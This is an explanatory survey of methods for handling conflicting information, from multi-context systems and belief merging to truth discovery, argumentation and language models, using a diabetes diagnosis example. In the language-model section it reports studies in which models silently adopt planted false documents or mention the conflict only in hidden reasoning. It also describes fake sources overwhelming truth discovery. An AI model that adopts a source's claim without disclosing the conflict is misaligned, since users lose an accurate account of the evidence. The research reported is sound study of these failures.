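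Privacy makes the search harder. Eiter, Fink and Schüller (2011), in *Approximations for Explanations of Inconsistency in Partially Known Multi-Context Systems*, give a method for finding upper and lower estimates of the possible diagnoses without seeing everything inside the contexts. It also suggests which questions to ask if the owner of a context will answer only a few. Other proposals stop a bridge rule from applying if it would cause a conflict. Weinzierl objects that this can silently discard important information, such as the patient's illness. Most of these proposals also require contexts to reveal how they reached their conclusions, which a company that sells access to its knowledge base is unlikely to do.

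### Why repairing each context is not enough

Each owner could instead use a method from earlier sections, such as belief revision or a paraconsistent logic. In Weinzierl's "managed" systems, a bridge rule can call for a context's statements to be revised or deleted as well as added, and a manager program makes the changes. The treatment system's manager could drop both insulin instructions and alert a doctor.

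If every context can handle any input and information never flows in a circle, an equilibrium always exists. If information does flow in a circle, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose the clinic lists a patient as waiting for a blood test unless the laboratory has a booking, and the laboratory books a test for everyone on the clinic's list. If the patient is on the list, the laboratory has a booking, so the patient should not be on the list. If the patient is not on the list, there is no booking, so the patient should be on it. There is no equilibrium, even though each rule is reasonable by itself and neither company has denied anything the other asserted. Weinzierl reports that once every context can handle any input, the only remaining cause of inconsistency is a circle like this one, which passes through an odd number of "nots".

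There is less evidence about how multi-context systems perform in practice. Eiter and Weinzierl mention three applications: METIS (2014), which helps people monitor ships, and earlier work on distributed information systems (2011) and ambient intelligence (2010). TU Wien's *Documentation* describes MCS-IE, a tool that computes diagnoses. Weinzierl found that exchanging large amounts of information would need more specialised algorithms. The list of applications doesn't show how often real networks lack an equilibrium, or whether people choose good repairs for the networks that lack one.

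### Who says what

Computers that manage access to files have a similar problem, because they have to act on statements from parties they don't control. In the early 1990s Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin developed a logic with the operator "says". As with any attributed report, "the clinic says T1" doesn't imply T1. If a party says several things, the logic treats it as also saying whatever follows from them.

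If the clinic says both T1 and "not T1", it says every other statement too, including that the pharmacy may release any medicine. But this doesn't imply that those statements are true, or that the laboratory says them. A pharmacy that takes orders only from the laboratory can carry on as before.

*First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2020) proves a guarantee of this type, which logicians call non-interference. One party's beliefs can affect what is provable about another's only if the second party trusts the first. For the guarantee to protect the pharmacy from the clinic's contradiction, several conditions have to hold:

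- There must be no chain of trust from the pharmacy to the clinic. If the pharmacy trusts the hospital and the hospital trusts the clinic, the contradiction can reach the pharmacy.
- The chain must not appear later. Some logics let a program derive new trust relationships as it reasons, and the 2020 theorem covers these.
- There must be no general rule that whatever the clinic says is true.

Limiting trust to one topic helps less than we might expect. Suppose the pharmacy trusts the clinic only about allergies. If the clinic says that the patient both is and is not allergic to penicillin, the pharmacy accepts both claims and then asserts every statement itself. Accepting only positive reports of allergies would be safer. The pharmacy would then conclude that the patient is allergic to every medicine, which is inconvenient but may not be a contradiction.

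Some "says" logics include the rule that everybody says whatever is true. If such a logic is classical, one mistake by a source has the same effect as a contradiction. Suppose the clinic says T1, and T1 is false. Then "not T1" is true, so the clinic says that too, and therefore says everything. A designer can avoid this by using a constructive logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false (excluded middle).

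Non-interference protects a knowledge base only if it doesn't trust the source of the problem. If the pharmacy trusts the clinic about type 1 and the laboratory about type 2, and accepts that nobody has both, it ends up with a contradiction even though each source is consistent on its own.

### Linked ontologies and peers

Distributed description logics connect ontologies that have different owners. Each ontology describes its own set of objects, and a relation matches objects in one with objects in another. An "into" rule might require that any object in a hospital's ontology that matches a member of a laboratory's class "type 2" belongs to the hospital's class "adult diabetes". An "onto" rule between the same classes would require every member of "adult diabetes" to match some member of "type 2".

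A contradictory ontology has no ordinary model, so one version of the theory gives it a "hole", an interpretation with no objects. If the laboratory's ontology is contradictory, nothing in it matches anything in the hospital's, so the "into" rule adds nothing and doesn't spread the contradiction. The "onto" rule can spread it, because the hospital's class has to be empty when the laboratory has no objects to match. If the hospital has put a patient in that class, its own ontology becomes contradictory too.

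Computers in a peer-to-peer system can join or leave at any time. Weinzierl says that research on these systems therefore tends to isolate faulty peers and ignore their information, without analysing what went wrong. This makes sense when a peer may soon leave, but in the insulin example neither the clinic nor the laboratory is faulty by itself. Isolating one of them means picking one of the two minimal diagnoses, possibly without anyone considering the danger to the patient. A pharmacist who finds no allergy on file also needs to know whether the system has ignored a peer that recorded one.

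### Mistaken identity

All these systems must identify which names refer to the same thing. On the semantic web, a link called owl:sameAs declares that two names do, and a reasoner may then apply every statement about one name to the other. Identity is also transitive, so one wrong link between two groups of 100 names creates 100 × 100 = 10,000 false identities.

In 2018 the sameAs.cc project collected more than 500 million links from the web, each stating that two names refer to the same thing, and grouped all the names that the links connected, directly or indirectly. The largest group had more than 170,000 names for what was supposedly one thing, including names for Albert Einstein and various countries.

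A wrong link may also explain the diabetes example. The clinic and the laboratory may have tested two different people named Ann Smith. Both diagnoses would then be correct, as would the rule that nobody has both types, and only the link between the two records would be false. A program that searches for repairs cannot find this error if it treats links as fixed. A designer can store links as ordinary facts that a repair may remove, but the program would still need evidence, such as different dates of birth, to prefer that repair.

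This conflict is at least visible. If the registry's blood group belongs to a third Ann Smith, it contradicts nothing on file, so whoever prepares the transfusion will receive it under every method in this section.

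## How can a system decide which source to believe?

Even when every record belongs to the right Ann Smith, a doctor who has to treat her today needs one diagnosis. One way to get a single view from conflicting reports is belief merging, which looks for the possible situations closest to what all the sources reported. Truth discovery estimates how reliable each source is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Argumentation treats claims as arguments and keeps those that withstand the attacks on them.

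### Belief merging

Belief revision gives priority to the newest report, whereas merging treats the sources as equals and combines all their reports at once. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, set out the standard postulates. Here E is the collection of reports, μ (mu) is the set of fixed rules, and Δμ(E) is the merged result:

- IC0 and IC1: Δμ(E) obeys the rules, and it is consistent if the rules are.
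- IC2: if the reports and the rules are consistent together, Δμ(E) is simply all of them combined.
- IC3: logically equivalent reports and rules give equivalent results.
- IC4: if two sources each obey the rules, the result of merging them is consistent with both or with neither.
- IC5 and IC6: if the results for two groups of sources have possibilities in common, merging the groups together gives exactly those possibilities.
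- IC7 and IC8: if somebody adds a rule and some of the chosen possibilities satisfy it, the new result is exactly those possibilities.

Programs usually meet these postulates by measuring how far each interpretation is from each source. The Hamming distance between two interpretations is the number of basic statements on which they differ. The distance from an interpretation to a source is its distance from the nearest interpretation consistent with the source's report. The program combines each interpretation's distances to all the sources into one score and keeps the interpretations with the lowest score.

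Suppose two sources report "p and q" and a third reports that neither holds:

| p | q | Distances to the three sources | Total | Greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| true | false | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| false | true | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| false | false | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |

Minimising the total distance picks "p and q", the majority's view. Minimising the greatest distance picks the two middle rows, so the merged view is that exactly one of p and q is true, which no source believes.

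Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguish between merging that represents a group's views and merging that tries to identify the true state of the world. Compromise is much easier to defend for the first purpose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, two friends want to buy a third person a book and take her out to dinner, while another friend wants to do neither. Doing one of the two is a fair compromise. But if two witnesses report that a thief had a gun and a mask, and a third saw neither, nobody should conclude that the thief had exactly one of them.

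Looking only at the greatest distance also breaks IC6, because it ignores differences in the smaller distances. Suppose one source is at distance 2 from both of two options, and another is at distance 0 from the first option and 1 from the second. The greatest distance is 2 for both, so the options tie, even though the first is closer to one source and no farther from the other. A refinement called leximax fixes this by comparing the greatest distances first, then the next greatest if those are equal, and so on. It satisfies all the postulates and gives the same answer about p and q.

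### Merging the diabetes reports

In the diabetes example all three sources accept the shared rules, so the clinic's report implies T1, "not T2" and D. The best candidates all have blood group O:

| Patient | Clinic | Laboratory | Registry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Type 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Diabetes of neither type | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No diabetes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

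Minimising the total leaves three rows tied, and D and O are true in all three. Leximax selects the third row, in which the patient has diabetes of neither type. Because this result contradicts both departments, it satisfies the fairness postulate, IC4.

The cause is double counting, since changing "type 1" to "type 2" alters two basic statements although the departments disagree on only one point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Duddy and Piggins raised this objection to Hamming distance in 2012. If the designer treats the type as a single item with the values 1, 2 and neither, both methods return "type 1 or type 2", along with D and O. A designer who uses merging must therefore decide carefully what counts as one step. In medicine it also seems wise to accept only results that at least one source allows, as Konieczny and Pino Pérez suggest for doctors who propose different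 treatments.

Merging has two advantages over reasoning from maximal consistent subsets. Under IC3, it makes no difference whether a clerk enters two claims separately or joins them with "and". Merging can also take into account how many sources hold each view. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, three of four experts think that a vaccine works for people over 65. Each view appears in a maximal consistent subset, so the subsets don't settle the question, but minimising the total distance selects the majority view.

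Deciding by majority makes manipulation easy, though. Konieczny and Pino Pérez define majority methods by an additional postulate, which requires a group's view to prevail if enough copies of the group take part. This is sensible for independent witnesses, but it also guarantees that anyone who creates enough fake accounts will win, and that a correct minority will lose to a large enough majority.

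Leximax has the opposite weakness. A hundred sources reporting "p and q" could not outvote one reporting "neither p nor q", so a single liar can move the result away from what all the others report. A source can also benefit from exaggerating. If the clinic grades an illness as 3 out of 3 and the laboratory thinks it is 1, the compromise is 2. If the laboratory reports 0 instead, the grade it believes, 1, ties with 2.

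### When a majority contradicts itself

Voting on each statement separately is simpler than measuring distances, but it can give an inconsistent result even when every voter is consistent. In the standard example, a defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. Three judges vote:

| | Contract forbade it? | Defendant did it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
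| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge follows the law, but a majority accepts each condition for liability and a majority also denies that the defendant is liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. It could easily arise in a hospital. If a drug is dangerous for exactly those patients who have both diabetes and kidney disease, a system that takes the majority value for each entry across three databases could record that a patient has both diseases and that the drug is safe for that patient.

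The court could vote only on the conditions and find the defendant liable, or vote only on liability and reach the opposite verdict. No clever voting rule avoids the difficulty entirely. Dietrich and List proved that, for sets of connected questions like this one, only a dictatorship satisfies all of the following conditions:

- the rule accepts any combination of consistent opinions;
- the result is always complete and consistent;
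- whatever everyone accepts is in the result;
- the result for each statement depends only on the votes about that statement.

A dictatorship here means that the result always copies the same voter. Merging avoids this by dropping the last condition, since a distance depends on all the statements together. The drawback is that this condition also discourages strategic voting. Merging doesn't settle the court's case either, because it produces a three-way tie. The inconsistent majority view has the smallest total distance, 3, but the law excludes it, and each judge's own opinion has a total of 4.

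### Weighing sources by their accuracy

A hospital may know that its sources aren't equally good. Suppose the laboratory is right 90% of the time and records type 2, while the clinic and a pharmacy are each right 70% of the time and record type 1. Assume that the patient has exactly one of the two types, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that the sources make their mistakes independently. The chance of getting these three reports is:

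- 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if the patient has type 2;
- 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if the patient has type 1.

The probability of type 2 is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or about 62%, so the one good source narrowly outweighs the two mediocre ones.

If the pharmacy copied the clinic's entry, its report adds no evidence. The two chances become 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the probability of type 2 rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%.

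Undetected copying can also change which answer seems most likely. A third independent source that agreed with the clinic and was 70% accurate would make type 1 more likely, at about 59%. If all three had the same origin, type 2 would stay at 79%. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) credits Balasubramanian and colleagues with showing that correlated errors can change the best answer in this way.

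Programs often implement the same calculation as a weighted vote. A source with accuracy r gets the weight log(r / (1 − r)), which is about 2.20 for the laboratory and 0.85 for each of the others. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Usually nobody knows the accuracy figures. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe how programs estimate them from the conflicting reports themselves:

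1. Start with a weight for each source, usually the same for all.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Give each source a new weight, based on how often it gave the chosen answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose sources A, B and C answer ten yes-or-no questions. All three agree on one question, B disagrees with the other two on four, C on another four, and A on one. A program that starts with a majority vote counts A as right on nine questions and B and C as right on six each. In the next round, it weights each source by its odds of being right. On the question where A disagreed with the others, A's answer gets a weight of 9 and the answer shared by B and C gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A wins. The program now scores A at 100% and the others at 50%.

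This may be correct, but the program now rates A as 100% accurate without having any known answers to check it against. Starting with a prior estimate of accuracy keeps the score below 100%, but it doesn't make the final confidence trustworthy. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident predictions, does not correct the confidence of weighted votes.

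The survey uses a table of politicians' birthplaces to show how a minority can win. Two of the three sources report that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and truth discovery correctly chooses Hawaii. But the table doesn't contain enough information to justify that choice. The source that reports Hawaii and one of the other two agree about three politicians, and each is outvoted once, the first over Obama and the second over George Washington. All three sources disagree about Mahatma Gandhi. The first two sources' patterns of agreement and disagreement are therefore identical apart from the names. A program that trusted the first source enough to choose Hawaii would have the same reason to accept the second's wrong answer about Washington. It would need more data, or outside knowledge of the sources, to tell them apart.

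*ALIVE* (2026) shows that the rate at which a source disagrees with the majority can differ from its true error rate by up to the majority's own error rate. If the majority is wrong on 20% of questions, a source that disagrees with it on only 10% could be wrong on 30%. Comparing sources can't reveal a mistake they all share, and a source that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that is right.

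Most of these methods also assume that each question has one correct answer, but a book, for example, can have several authors. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that majority voting does worse on data where a question can have several correct answers.

### Copied and correlated errors

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because good sources agree on correct answers anyway. If two independent sources are each wrong 30% of the time and spread their errors evenly over ten wrong answers, they make the same mistake on only 0.9% of questions (0.3 × 0.3 / 10). A much higher rate suggests that one copied the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, used shared mistakes to detect copying between websites and gave copied claims less weight.

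To detect copying, a system has to know which answers are mistakes. If the copiers form a majority, their answers look correct and the copying goes undetected. Berti-Equille (2026) demonstrated this and compared alternatives in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, using 13 question-answering programs as the sources. The programs ran on only five language models, all small and available for anyone to download. The six programs that shared the weakest model were right 43% to 49% of the time, and the four that shared the strongest were right 76% to 83% of the time.

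Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, gives each program in a group of k related ones 1/k of a vote, and then estimates accuracy much as before. It can identify related programs from their shared model or from how often they give the same answers, right or wrong. These are the results on 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% |
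| Dawid–Skene, a standard truth-discovery method from 1979 | 50.0% |
| BP-TD, grouping programs by shared model | 71.6% |
| Best single program, chosen using questions with known answers | 82.3% |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple vote because it treated agreement as a sign of accuracy. On 98.8% of the questions, it gave the answer most common among the six weak programs. It did beat majority voting on simulated sources that made independent errors, so the method can work.

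BP-TD's success depended on whether the largest group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille also tested many smaller random selections of the 13 programs. On MMLU, BP-TD beat majority voting in 98% of the selections in which the largest group was not the most accurate. When the largest group was the most accurate, BP-TD lost in 84% of the selections because it discarded good votes. Two statistics that might have distinguished the two cases without known answers both failed to do so.

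This is the most useful finding for a hospital, because it means that analyzing the reports, however cleverly, can't replace checking some of them. With 20 checked questions, choosing the best program gave 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD. A hospital would probably learn more about its departments by checking 20 diagnoses against a definitive test than by using a sophisticated algorithm. The experiment left out larger models, whose mistakes may be less similar.

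### Sources that lie on purpose

An attacker can make fake sources agree on the same false value. In *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026) tested four truth-discovery methods against such sources on two datasets. All four methods collapsed once there were roughly as many fake sources as honest sources giving the most popular honest answer. In the dataset on book authorship, between five and ten fake sources per book were enough.

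The KNDB database ranks entries first by kind. A measured value beats one derived from other entries, and a derived value beats one that a program inferred, however high the program's stated confidence. The database assigns these labels, so writers can't choose them. It uses information that a new fake source lacks, such as how many books a shop has already listed. Repeating an inferred claim therefore doesn't let it outrank a measured or derived value.

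This is a good defence against new accounts, but the tests exclude attackers who take over a trusted source or patiently build up a history. Two of the rival methods did better than KNDB on one dataset when there were few fake sources. When two entries are otherwise equal, KNDB keeps the older one, and it scored zero on three tests in which the newest value was always correct.

### Attack and defence

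The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to resolve conflicts without counting or scoring sources. In his argumentation frameworks, a program needs to know only which arguments attack which others. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each of its attackers, some member of the set attacks that attacker. The set is admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members. Two kinds of acceptable set, which Dung called extensions, matter here:

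- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- The grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. The program adds whatever those arguments defend, and continues until there is nothing to add.

In the diabetes example, T1 and T2 attack each other, and nothing attacks O. Suppose a nurse reports that the laboratory mixed up two samples (M), which attacks T2. Later, a DNA test shows that the sample was the patient's after all (N), which attacks M.

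| Arguments on file | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, O | {O} | {T1, O} and {T2, O} |
| T1, T2, O, M | {M, T1, O} | {M, T1, O} |
| T1, T2, O, M, N | {N, O} | {N, T1, O} and {N, T2, O} |

In the second row, M defeats the only argument against T1, so the program accepts the clinic's diagnosis. The DNA test then defeats M and restores the deadlock. D follows from every preferred extension once the program applies the rules.

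The preferred extensions in the first row are also the two repairs of the hospital's data. In general, preferred extensions and repairs are the same when the rules only forbid combinations of facts. Mahmood and colleagues handle conflicts among more than two facts by letting several arguments jointly attack another. In one of their examples, a shipment may not carry orders to different places. A violation involves four facts, namely the two orders in the shipment and the two customers' addresses, so any three of them jointly attack the fourth.

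Mahmood and colleagues' main new result covers rules that require facts to be present, such as "every department has an employee". For each department's entry, they add an artificial argument that attacks both the entry and itself. Because it attacks itself, this argument can't be in any extension, but the department's entry still needs a defence against it, which only the entry of one of its employees can provide. A department with no employees on file is therefore left out, as it is in a repair. They prove that the repairs match the preferred extensions even when a database has both kinds of rule.

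A stricter standard, the stable extension, fails in that case because it must attack every argument it leaves out. The department without employees is left out, but no extension can attack it because its only attacker, the artificial argument, is left out too.

The translation lets database designers explain missing answers, since a program can show which attack removed a fact and why no defence succeeded. Choosing between T1 and T2 still requires a preference or a further argument.

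The framework doesn't count arguments, so ten copies of the clinic's entry have no more effect than one. A correct minority view stays in at least one preferred extension if it can answer every attack. But a single argument can defeat any number of others, even if it is a bad one. If the nurse invented the story about mixed-up samples, a single lie produced the result in the second row of the table. A false entry can also remove a true one from the grounded extension merely by contradicting it. A hospital would need rules about who may enter an attack and what evidence they must supply.

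### What disappears if only the winner is stored

If the hospital accepts the laboratory's diagnosis with 62% support, stores "type 2" and deletes the three reports, the entry looks the same as one with 99% support.

The hospital also can't correct the calculation without the original reports and a record of where they came from. If an audit shows that the laboratory is right only 60% of the time, the probability of type 2 falls to about 22%, and the hospital should switch to type 1. If the audit shows instead that the pharmacy copied the clinic, the hospital should become more confident in type 2.

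If a system stores only the winning answer and updates that when new evidence arrives, it may not get the same result as it would by updating each source's view and combining them again. Dietrich and List (2024), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prove that no method can guarantee the same result while meeting certain other reasonable conditions. For example, suppose 40 sources support one answer, 35 a second and 25 a third. If new evidence rules out the first answer, the full list still shows that the second has more support than the third, but a system that stored only the winner has no basis for choosing between them.

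KNDB keeps some of this information by recording each displaced entry in a separate table, along with the reason it was displaced, such as a lower-ranked kind or lower confidence. The philosopher Jon Williamson would go further and combine the evidence behind people's judgments instead of the judgments themselves. The laboratory would then supply its antibody results as well as its conclusion, "type 2", and a specialist could reassess the results without having to decide how far to trust that conclusion.

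Deleting the rejected reports also distorts later estimates of reliability. If another hospital copies the stored "type 2" into its own records, a truth-discovery program will find two databases that agree with the laboratory and no record that disagrees.

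## How do language models handle conflicting sources?

A hospital could also give the departments' reports to a language model and ask which type of diabetes the patient has. The model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using billions of numbers set during training. It has no list of stored statements that a program could check for consistency, and no fixed rules for what follows from what. Contradictory reports therefore don't cause explosion, and the model is unlikely to conclude that the patient is a stone. However, its answer may change if the user rewords the question or reorders the reports.

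A language model can run into three kinds of conflict:

- Two documents in front of it disagree, like the clinic's report and the laboratory's.
- A document disagrees with what the model learned in training.
- The model's own answers disagree, as when it confirms a claim and then, in reply to another question, refutes it.

### When search results disagree

Many systems first search the web or a set of files and then have a model answer from what they find. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 queries with about nine search results each. Expert annotators decided why the results differed, if they did, which determined what a good answer should look like:

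| Type | Example | Queries | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 161 | one direct answer |
| Complementary | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | 115 | combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | 115 | summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | 62 | the latest figure |
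| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 5 | the correct date only |

Some apparent conflicts disappeared on closer reading. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the previews gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles were about different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car.

Models in 2025 did worst on conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a mode that reasons before answering, gave the expected kind of answer to only 36% of these queries. Typical mistakes were presenting only one side or strongly favouring one. The share rose to 73% when the model first labelled the type of conflict itself, and to 88% when it received the annotators' label. When the sources agreed, classifying first lowered the score slightly, from 78% to 75%.

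*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) repeated much of this work. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 70% of the conflicts correctly, compared with 61% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older model still wrote the answers, and without any conflict label it gave the expected kind of answer 88% of the time, compared with the 66% Cattan and colleagues had reported for it. Both teams used a language model as the judge, and Khatri and colleagues say theirs was more generous, so much of the apparent failure in 2025 may have come from strict grading.

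The benefit of labels that tell a model why its sources disagree also depended on the judge. Correct labels helped by 7.4 and 5.7 points according to the two judges that Khatri and colleagues tried. Labels that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted helped by 3.7 points according to one judge and not at all according to the other, so it is less clear that a model benefits from its own guess.

Shuffling the search results changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's classification of 9.4% of the queries, although repeating the same request unchanged also changed 3.4%. Belief revision also depends on order, but a rule determines how, and a designer can change that rule.

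Because real misinformation was rare in the data, Khatri and colleagues planted some. They took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and, for each, rewrote one page to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 52% of these cases as misinformation and 20% as some other kind of disagreement, and reported no conflict in the remaining 28%.

Conflicting sources can make a model's answers less accurate as well as less balanced. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports one test in which GPT-5.1's score fell from 90% to 47% when its sources conflicted.

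### When a document contradicts the model

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models in November 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers started with 150 difficult questions about health, psychology and economics and kept 86 that every model got right at least 80% of the time, to be sure the models knew the answers. For each question, another model then wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

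On multiple-choice versions of these questions, the models usually switched to the document's answer. Across these and two older sets of questions, about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. In the most common failure, which Luo and colleagues call "silent adoption", the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict. In "flagged adoption", the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models (Qwen and DeepSeek) often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in their answers, and many chat programs hide the reasoning.

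The models did somewhat better on realistic tasks, such as writing an official leaflet based on the false document. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the error, while Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. But all five models struggled with plausible errors. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents and only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users are also least likely to catch plausible errors, so a warning would help most with those.

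A model is often right to follow a document instead of its training. A hospital that has just changed its dosing guideline, for example, wants the model to use the new one. In this experiment the documents were always wrong, so the rate of switching is weak evidence of how well the models choose between sources in general. It is more worrying that the models rarely disclosed the conflict, because a user would want to know about it whichever source is right. Luo and colleagues gave the models no standing instructions, so a hospital might get more warnings by asking for them.

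Prompting alone may not make models acknowledge both sides of a conflict, though. *ConflictScore* (June 2026) had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports from contradictory passages. Changing the prompt seemed to make little difference to whether the reports did so, and the paper suggests that training on conflicts may be necessary. These are small models, and the paper calls its results suggestive.

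A model that mentions a conflict may still handle it badly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (August 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on conflicting memories about a user. The models were better at recognising and explaining a conflict than at expressing suitable uncertainty or asking a question that would help resolve it. In the diabetes example, such a model would point out that the diagnoses differ, then recommend a treatment without asking for another test.

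Success also varies with the task. *KC-Bench* (September 2026) tested models that carry out tasks for users. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 80% of the personal-assistant tasks but only 7% of those in a category called "Region". A hospital should therefore test a model on the kind of conflict the hospital faces before relying on it.

### Searching for contradictions in Wikipedia

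All these experiments gave the model the conflicting information directly, but in a large collection somebody has to find it first. Wikipedia states that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title to 1492, the year he was born. An editor reading either page alone would have no reason to suspect an error.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a program that takes one fact and repeatedly searches for passages that might contradict it. The researchers ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real inconsistencies, or 3.3% of the sample. With 99% confidence, the rate for the whole encyclopedia is between 1.6% and 5.0%, not counting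 contradictions that CLAIRE missed. Even the lower figure implies tens of millions of inconsistent facts.

In a larger set of confirmed inconsistencies, more than half involved numbers, and many of those were off-by-one errors. CLAIRE also raised false alarms by confusing people who shared a name, comparing facts from different periods, and treating "Alice believes Earth is flat" as contradicting "Bob believes Earth is round". Attributing each claim to the person who holds it should prevent the last mistake.

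About half of CLAIRE's alerts in the random sample were wrong, so it is too unreliable to be allowed to delete anything. It works better as an assistant: eight experienced editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools. Without human help, it gave a random inconsistent fact a higher suspicion score than a random consistent one about 75% of the time. That result used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may well do better.

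### Asking for both sides

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, connect a language model to a paraconsistent logic. Their program prompts the model separately to verify and to refute each basic statement. The two answers together give one of Belnap's four values.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 800 claims, half of them false. The three larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims, and did neither for about 11%. With one style of prompt, the GPT models gave "both" for 59% of the claims and the Claude models for 20%. Since the claims were the same, "both" often reflected the model's habits and not a real dispute. (These models are now old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less often.)

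When the program counted only definite verdicts, its score on short factual questions rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it gave definite verdicts on only 58% of the claims. This comparison favors the program, which could skip claims on which the model was confused, while the ordinary judge, which asked one question per claim, had to judge every claim. A fairer test would let the ordinary judge skip the 42% of claims it was least certain about.

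The logic then combines the values. Allen and colleagues store the model's first verdict on each statement so that it cannot change during a proof, and they prove that the logic remains sound and complete. The right conclusions therefore follow from whatever values the model supplies, but those values may be wrong, and a wrong value stays stored until somebody clears it.

Their main demonstration is a medication knowledge base with 228 entries, including deliberately false rules such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 contradictions between the knowledge base and the model, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules classified as non-addictive. It could still reason about the other drugs, because its logic doesn't allow every statement to be derived from a contradiction.

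The false rules didn't contradict anything in the knowledge base, so an ordinary consistency check could not have found them. Repairs could not have helped either, since they treat the rules as correct. But the researchers planted obvious errors that a model trained on a wide range of text should recognise. It is less clear how well the method would handle a subtle error in a hospital's own rules.

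Suppose the program gave a model the three reports and the rules from the diabetes example and asked for evidence on each side. A careful model would answer:

| Statement | Evidence for? | Evidence against? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | yes | yes | both |
| T2 | yes | yes | both |
| D | yes | no | true |
| O | yes | no | true |

With Belnap's logic alone, the program cannot conclude D, because it has to derive D from a disputed diagnosis. Here the model can assess D directly from the reports, since both departments' diagnoses imply it. But the model is not guaranteed to do so, and the logic provides no way to check whether it has.

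### Do three scores separate conflict from ignorance?

A single probability can't distinguish conflict from ignorance. Neutrosophic logic, which the mathematician Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s, uses three scores between 0 and 1, for truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F). The scores don't have to add up to 1.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked four older OpenAI models to score five sentences this way, five times each. They then asked again with the requirement that the scores add up to 1. These are the averages for three of the sentences (the last column follows from the other two constrained scores):

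| Sentence | T, free | I, free | F, free | T, sum of 1 | I, sum of 1 | F, sum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of stars is even (ignorance) | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| This sentence is false (paradox) | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Lying to save a life is both right and wrong (moral conflict) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The free scores separate moral conflict from ignorance much better than the constrained scores do. But the free scores for paradox and ignorance are nearly the same, while the constrained scores for those two are far apart.

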